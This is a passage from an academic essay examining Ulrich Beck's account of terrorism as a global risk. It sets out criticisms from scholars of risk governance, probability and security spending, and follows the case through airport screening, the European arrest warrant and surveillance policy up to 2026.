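Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, accept that precaution became central after 2001 but reject Beck's explanation. They belong to the governmentality approach, which follows the French philosopher Michel Foucault in studying risk as a set of techniques for governing people. Beck had written in *The Terrorist Threat* that the hidden issue in world risk society is "how to feign control over the uncontrollable". Aradau and van Munster reply that officials did much more than pretend,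 and describe an "insatiable quest for knowledge" in which governments profiled populations, collected intelligence and extended surveillance. Beck's theory does not explain why governments worked so hard to calculate the risk of terrorism, because it treats that risk as incalculable.

Their other objection, apart from the dispute over insurance, is that Beck treats risks as things that exist in the world and have the same features everywhere. For Aradau and van Munster, a problem such as crime or migration becomes a risk when officials start to measure, sort and manage it as one. Precaution against terrorism, they argue, combines four ways of thinking:

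- Zero risk: insurance tolerates accidents that it can pay for, but precaution treats any level of risk as unacceptable. Aradau and van Munster link this to the British "shoot-to-kill" policy, under which police killed an innocent man two weeks after the London bombings of July 2005.
- Worst case: officials plan for the most terrible scenario they can imagine, however thin the evidence for it.
- Reversed burden of proof: suspects have to show that they are harmless. Britain held foreign suspects without trial in Belmarsh prison, and the evidence in one case reportedly included boots donated to Chechen rebels.
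- Serious and irreversible damage: since no payment could make good the harm, governments try to stop people before they have done anything.

Aradau and van Munster also explain how officials' search for knowledge leads them to make decisions without it. Profiling picks out higher-risk groups. But the British government's report on the 2005 bombings found the four bombers "unexceptional", and if anyone might be a terrorist, officials have a reason to watch everyone. They then collect more data than they can interpret and still have to decide whom to detain. Beck had hoped that uncontrollable risks would open decisions to slow public debate, but precaution favours speed and moves decisions from courts to administrators.

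This criticism applies more strongly to the 2002 essay than to the 2006 lecture. In the lecture, Beck said that the discovery of unknown dangers forces states to renew and expand their claim to knowledge and control, which partly explains the surveillance. But Aradau and van Munster examine how officials select, watch and detain people, which Beck never did.

Managhan, in *We all dreamed it*, criticizes both accounts. Beck assumes that fear follows from real changes in the world, which doesn't explain why people fear some risks and ignore others. Aradau and van Munster write as though the war on terror had a logic of its own, and so overlook the people whose fears and desires drive it. They say that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq do not reflect a rediscovery of militarism. Managhan thinks that such language makes the wars look more reasonable than they were. The history of the Iraq dossier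 supports this view, since particular officials removed the caveats.

### How large the danger is

Other critics ask whether terrorism is dangerous enough to justify the response. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he argues that terrorists exploit this habit and that the law often responds to it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe two experiments. In one, people read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water and said what they would pay to remove the risk. The amount did not vary even when the risk was ten times as high. In the other, people named the payment they would want for facing a painful but harmless electric shock, and asked for about as much when the chance of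 a shock was 1 per cent as when it was certain. Neither experiment concerned terrorism, but both show that fear can make people respond to a risk with little regard for its probability.

The odds of dying in a terrorist attack are low. Phillips and Pohl put a New Yorker's chance in 2001 at 0.0375 per cent, or about 1 in 2,700. Even that seems too high, since it equals 3,000 deaths among 8 million residents, and many of the dead lived outside the city. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Overblown* that the United States could readily absorb even an attack that killed thousands if it did not overreact. According to The New Republic's review of the book, some 40,000 Americans die in car accidents every year. Mueller also blamed a "terrorism industry", including politicians and bureaucrats, that benefits from the attention.

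Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart later calculated the risk in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). Terrorists killed about 3,300 people in the United States from 1970 to 2007, or 87 a year. In a country of 300 million, the yearly chance of being killed by terrorists was 1 in 3.5 million, compared with about 1 in 7,500 for car accidents. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group in Sydney, counted about 7,500 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2024, roughly one for every million people. More than half were in the Sahel, south of the Sahara.

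Mueller and Stewart then asked how many attacks the extra American spending on domestic security, about $75 billion a year, would have to address to pay for itself. Their example was a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. If each attack would cause $100 million of damage and the new measures remove 45 per cent of the risk, the answer is $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day.

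Beck said in 2006 that it is "irrelevant" whether the world is objectively safer than ever before, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act. This is convincing as a description of politics, and Sunstein's research supports it.

Beck could also have questioned the choice of attack. On the same assumptions, the spending would be justified if an attack causing $200 billion of damage, roughly the scale of 11 September, would otherwise happen every 14 months. For a nuclear explosion costing $5 trillion, once every 30 years would be enough. Nobody knows the true rate or can work it out from past deaths.

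The size of the danger still matters when the worst case is uncertain. Beck himself accused politicians of overreacting, which makes sense only if a response can be too large for the danger it addresses.

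## Beck's critique of security politics

Beck accused governments of overreacting to terrorism. He also thought they had taken over describing the danger, using ideas about war and national defence that no longer applied.

### Who defines the enemy

When a company wants to build a chemical plant, scientists working for the company and for protesters can publish rival estimates of the danger, and a court can compare them. Intelligence on a terrorist group is secret, and the agencies that hold it work for the government that wants to act on it. In Beck's terms, the state then controls most of the relations of definition. It replaces the dispute between experts with an enemy image, a simplified public picture of who the terrorist is. In January 2002, for example, President Bush grouped Iraq, Iran and North Korea together as an "axis of evil", although Iraq and Iran had fought each other for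 eight years and none of the three had carried out the attacks of 11 September.

Beck thought such rhetoric also strengthened the terrorists. *Individualizace války*, a Czech abridgement of his essay *The Silence of Words*, lists what magnifies the effect of an attack, including the media's picture of constant danger and the American president's judgement that civilisation is at stake. A president who says this gives a small group the standing of a world power, and can then ask for extraordinary powers to fight it. Cebeci (2012), in *Defining the "New Terrorism"*, describes a similar "circle of empowerment", in which a disproportionate response brings the terrorists recruits and public support.

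Cebeci combines Beck with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that politics rests on telling friend from enemy. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, an emergency that existing law does not cover. Cebeci argues that the United States, as the most powerful state, determines what everyone else knows about global terrorism, and portrays the terrorist as inhuman and therefore without rights. Governments can then break the rules of war, and the exception becomes the norm. This goes further than Beck's complaint about simplification, because it explains what governments can do with a simplified enemy. At Guantánamo Bay, the United States denied prisoners basic rights on the ground that they were "enemy combatants". It still held 15 of them in January 2025. Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, however, the American president did not decide alone. The Supreme Court ruled in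 2004 and again in 2008 that the prisoners could challenge their detention in American courts.

Governments can also move an enemy image from one group to another. In February 2025 the United States designated eight Latin American gangs and drug cartels as terrorist organisations. That September it began killing people in strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. It released videos of the strikes but little evidence about who was on board.

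Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, thinks Beck misjudged the politics of shared dangers. Beck had hoped they would open up public debate, but Mythen replies that governments can use them to silence opposition, as Bush and Blair did when they presented inaction as the reckless choice. He adds that officials and the media attached the fear of "new terrorism" to people the public already distrusted, such as asylum seekers. Mythen and Walklate (2006), in *Criminology and Terrorism*, warned that countermeasures might change whole communities for the worse in ways nobody had anticipated.

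British policing supports Beck's critics. In 2009–10 officers used a terrorism law to stop and search about 100,000 people without needing any suspicion. They arrested none of them for terrorism, and they stopped black and Asian people far more often than white people. Beck did see the danger of racism, predicting in November 2001 that fear of terrorism would feed a fear of foreigners "spiked with the poison of racism". But his claim that everyone now has to prove their harmlessness hides how unequally police and border guards demand the proof. Mythen (2018) still applied several of Beck's concepts to terrorism, including organised irresponsibility, in *Thinking with Ulrich Beck*.

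### War, crime and defence

In *The Silence of Words*, Beck criticised nearly all the terms politicians used after the attacks. An "enemy" in the old sense has an army that wins or loses and a government that signs a peace treaty, but the hijackers' hatred ruled out negotiation and therefore peace. He found "crime" inadequate too, because the damage resembled that of a battle and the police had no means of dealing with attackers who feared nothing. Yet an army that responds with carpet bombing may recruit new followers for bin Laden. Beck also questioned the word "defend", asking who would once have imagined soldiers defending Germany's internal security in remote Afghan valleys.

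Suicide attackers posed a further difficulty because they confess and execute themselves in the same act, leaving a court nobody to try. Beck thought that their deaths also destroyed the link to whoever had sent them. He called the networks behind them "NGOs of violence" that, like Greenpeace and Amnesty International, act across borders without a territory of their own.

Beck objected that the victim of an attack was acting as prosecutor, judge and executioner. As a remedy, he proposed an international convention that would let any country prosecute terrorism as a crime against humanity. States that refused to ratify it would face collective sanctions. The United Nations has been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000, and in 2025 its members still could not agree on a definition.

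In *Between Past and Future*, Fine and Chernilo (2003) quote Beck's statement that 11 September "stands for the complete collapse of language" and object that he dismisses traditional categories too soon. They argue that social theorists have always felt they were living through a crisis, but that the classical ones explained it with concepts that also applied to the past. Cebeci's survey of earlier research supports them, although it had another purpose. Each generation of analysts called the terrorism of its own day new. In 1982 Stephen Sloan was already writing about non-state attackers without a territory and a blurred line between public and private force.

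The category of crime also worked better than Beck expected. Investigators identified the hijackers within days and traced them to al-Qaeda, so the hijackers' deaths did not conceal who had organised the attacks. In 2006 an ordinary federal court in Virginia sentenced one conspirator, Zacarias Moussaoui, to life in prison. The military commissions at Guantánamo, which the government set up for prisoners it wanted to treat neither as soldiers nor as ordinary criminals, have done much worse. Prosecutors there first charged Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the accused planner of the attacks, in 2008. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out a plea deal that would have settled his case without a trial.

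Beck had an answer to part of this. He wrote that obsolete concepts "nonetheless continue to govern our thinking and acting", so he did not claim that people had stopped using them. A government can launch a war on terror whether or not "war" is the right word. He was also right that the border between war and crime had blurred. But the United States did much of the blurring itself when it chose the rules of war for some purposes and those of criminal justice for others. The collapse of language that Beck described was largely a government using unclear terms to its advantage.

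### The Chernobyl of globalization

Beck called the attacks the Chernobyl of globalization. He thought they had discredited neoliberalism, much as the reactor explosion had discredited the promise that nuclear power was safe.

Beck's main evidence was airport security. In the United States, private companies screened passengers. According to Beck, they used part-time staff who earned about six dollars an hour, less than people selling snacks. He said these workers had a few hours of training and stayed no longer than six months on average. He thought American faith in the market had made the country vulnerable, and that governments should have public professionals run airport security before restricting anyone's rights.

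Congress did what he asked almost at once. The Senate voted 100 to 0 in October 2001 for federal airport screeners, and on 19 November Bush signed the law that created the Transportation Security Administration. When reporters had asked earlier whether spending $40 billion on the war against terrorism contradicted the White House's free-market beliefs, its spokesman answered that "national security comes first."

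But the quality of the screeners explains less than Beck supposed. Federal rules at the time let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches, so well-paid staff would have let them through too. Many European airports also used private screening companies but trained and paid the staff better, which suggests that standards mattered more than who employed the screeners. Public employment did not guarantee good work. In 2015 undercover investigators got fake weapons and explosives past federal screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Federal screeners also had to wait for their pay during the 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. About twenty American airports, including San Francisco, use private screeners under federal supervision.

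In 2006 Beck extended the analogy to the Asian financial crisis and Hurricane Katrina, which in his view had also made people ask whether a minimal state was enough. He quoted then-Senator Barack Obama, who said the officials in charge of New Orleans seemed to assume that every American could fill a car with $100 of gasoline and pay for a hotel by credit card. But Beck noticed that American politicians made an exception for the military, calling for a larger one while leaving individuals to provide for their own social security.

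That exception weakens the comparison with Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government closed the country's reactors. No Western government abandoned free-market policies after 2001, and Bush cut taxes again in 2003. The attacks led states to take a larger role in airport security and intelligence but left the rest of the neoliberal programme almost unchanged.

Markets also expanded into security. Krahmann, in *The Commodification of Security in the Risk Society*, argues that Beck expected global dangers to create a demand for cosmopolitan politics and overlooked the firms that sell protection to individuals. The idea of risk suits these firms because anybody can imagine another danger that has never happened. They deal with a danger's consequences but not its causes, so customers always need more protection. Krahmann suspects that Beck generalised from Germany,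 where alarm about dying forests in the 1970s and 1980s helped bring the Greens into government. By contrast, when Al Gore's film about global warming reached Britain and America in 2006, newspapers started columns on green shopping.

Her figures don't show much about terrorism. British security firms' £4 billion turnover in 2005 includes protection against burglars, and her estimate that private clients buy 70 to 90 per cent of such services comes from private conversations with industry leaders. Americans did demand a political solution for their airports, but it was a national one. Her main point still holds, that frightened people may want private guards or a stronger national government instead of a cosmopolitan solution.

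### Giving up autonomy to gain sovereignty

Beck did not want to return to the old nation-state, which he argued could no longer protect its citizens because their safety depended on what the police did in other countries. Once investigators had found "terrorist sleepers" in Hamburg, German domestic policy mattered to the security of the United States. The alliance against terrorism was supposed to protect states' internal security, whereas earlier alliances had protected them from foreign armies.

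Beck had written in the *New Statesman* that states must give up parts of their sovereignty to control their own destiny, which sounds like a contradiction. *The Silence of Words* resolves it by distinguishing autonomy, a state's freedom to decide alone, from sovereignty, its actual power to influence world politics and to improve its citizens' security and welfare. A state can therefore gain sovereignty by giving up some autonomy.

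The European arrest warrant is a good test of Beck's argument. European Union governments adopted it in June 2002, and it took effect in January 2004. A judge in one country issues the warrant, and a court in another must normally hand over the suspect, without a decision by ministers. Each state loses some freedom to protect people on its own soil and in return can reach suspects abroad. Before the warrant, France waited ten years for Britain to extradite Rachid Ramda, who was wanted for the 1995 Paris bombings. Under the warrant, Italy took less than two months to hand over one of the men who had tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005.

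National courts put up some resistance. In 2005 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law implementing the warrant because it protected citizens too little, and freed Mamoun Darkazanli, a Hamburg businessman whom Spain accused of supporting al-Qaeda. Parliament passed a law with stronger protections the next year. The warrant still applies throughout the European Union. Britain left the Union largely to regain autonomy, yet negotiated a close substitute for the warrant. This is about as much support for Beck's distinction as one could expect to find.

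Beck was less convincing when he questioned who decides on war. The sociologist Max Weber had treated that decision as an essential power of the state. Beck asked who now made it for the people of Munich, and considered candidates from the city council to the UN Security Council. Eleven days after his article appeared, the German parliament voted to deploy troops against terrorism. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had tied the deployment to a vote of confidence, which he won with two votes more than he needed. NATO had put pressure on Germany, but parliament could have refused.

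Weak states also lose more autonomy through cooperation than strong ones do. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards negotiations with Russia. American unilateralism has continued, contrary to Beck's early hopes. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which it had helped to found.

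### Surveillance states and cosmopolitan states

States that cooperate need not become more liberal. Beck distinguished between surveillance states and cosmopolitan states. Surveillance states use their joint power to turn themselves into a fortress, in which the military and the security services gain while freedom and democracy shrink. He feared that this could end in a "democratic authoritarianism" that is flexible towards the world market but rigid at home. Cosmopolitan states cooperate just as closely but recognise the rights and differences of others, inside and outside their borders, and fight the causes of terrorism as well as the terrorists.

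Beck modelled the second type on the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which he said ended Europe's religious wars by separating church and state. He argued that states could now separate from the nation in the same way, so that people with different national identities could live together under one constitution. His history is doubtful, since most rulers kept an official church after 1648 and the treaties protected only some Christian minorities. But the treaties do show that enemies can agree to coexist without settling what divides them.

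Both types appeared together in *Re-Ordering the World*, a British collection published in 2002. In his chapter, Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, called for eavesdropping, access to suspects' hard disks and bank accounts, and advance screening of every air passenger. Beck asked in his for accountable information on "how much security we are gaining – if any!" in return for each loss of liberty.

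Governments mostly followed Barak. The Patriot Act widened American surveillance in October 2001, and in 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans and exchanging intelligence on a huge scale with allied agencies. An independent federal board then carried out something like Beck's accounting, and reported in 2014 that it could not find a single threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The board judged another programme, which targets foreigners abroad, to be valuable, and Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024. But in January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it too small to function normally.

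Europe produced both types at once. In 2005 Mythen criticised a plan by the British home secretary, Charles Clarke, to make companies store records of phone calls and emails for at least a year, noting that it had no basis in European law. Clarke and his colleagues then helped to create one, and in 2006 the European Union required all its members to have such data stored for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck the rule down in 2014 as a violation of privacy. Intelligence allies can also restrain one another. In November 2025 Britain reportedly stopped giving the United States information about suspected drug boats because it considered American strikes on them illegal, though the American secretary of state denied the report.

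Beck called the two forms of state ideal types, which allowed for mixtures. That makes his forecast less likely to be wrong but also less informative, since almost any alliance will have some features of each. Fine and Chernilo's more basic objection is that Beck confuses the present with the future he hopes for, because he describes a cosmopolitan order as if it were already emerging while also recommending it as the right choice. Mythen wrote in 2005 that Beck's call for cooperation seemed to be ignored. This was too harsh on police matters, as the arrest warrant shows.

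Beck came to worry about cosmopolitan language. In his 2006 lecture he warned that governments were using the call for justice and human rights to justify invading other countries, and named the Iraq War as the latest example of "fake cosmopolitanism". Tony Blair had written in *Re-Ordering the World*, in a chapter on the power of world community, that the West could no longer enjoy the good life without regard to everyone else. A year later he took Britain into Iraq. Beck insisted on a clear distinction between true and false cosmopolitanism but admitted that it was hard to draw, because governments are most tempted to misuse ideals that people respect. One possible test is whether the people an intervention is supposed to help have any say in it, which would at least follow from Beck's demand that states recognise others.

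### The nation-state as a unit of study

Beck thought that sociologists had made the same mistake as governments. He called it "methodological nationalism", the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural unit of society, so that researchers study German society or American security as if each were complete in itself. A researcher who counted only the attacks on German soil in 2001 would have missed the three suicide pilots who had lived in Hamburg.

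*The paths not (yet) taken*, an article on Beck and security studies, applies this demand to the American National Security Strategy of 2015. It describes a reality that crosses borders alongside a lasting tradition of seeing everything from a national perspective. This account is more convincing than Beck's remark that the nation-state was a "zombie", dead but apparently still alive, because national parliaments and courts went on deciding who would fight and whom to hand over.

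Fine and Chernilo's defence of the classics applies here too. Concepts such as class and the division of labour were never limited to a single country, so sociologists could already use them to study the world before Beck called for new ones. Some differences also appear only when researchers compare nations. Krahmann had to compare nations to argue that Beck's theory was too German, and Beck did the same whenever he contrasted European fears with American ones.
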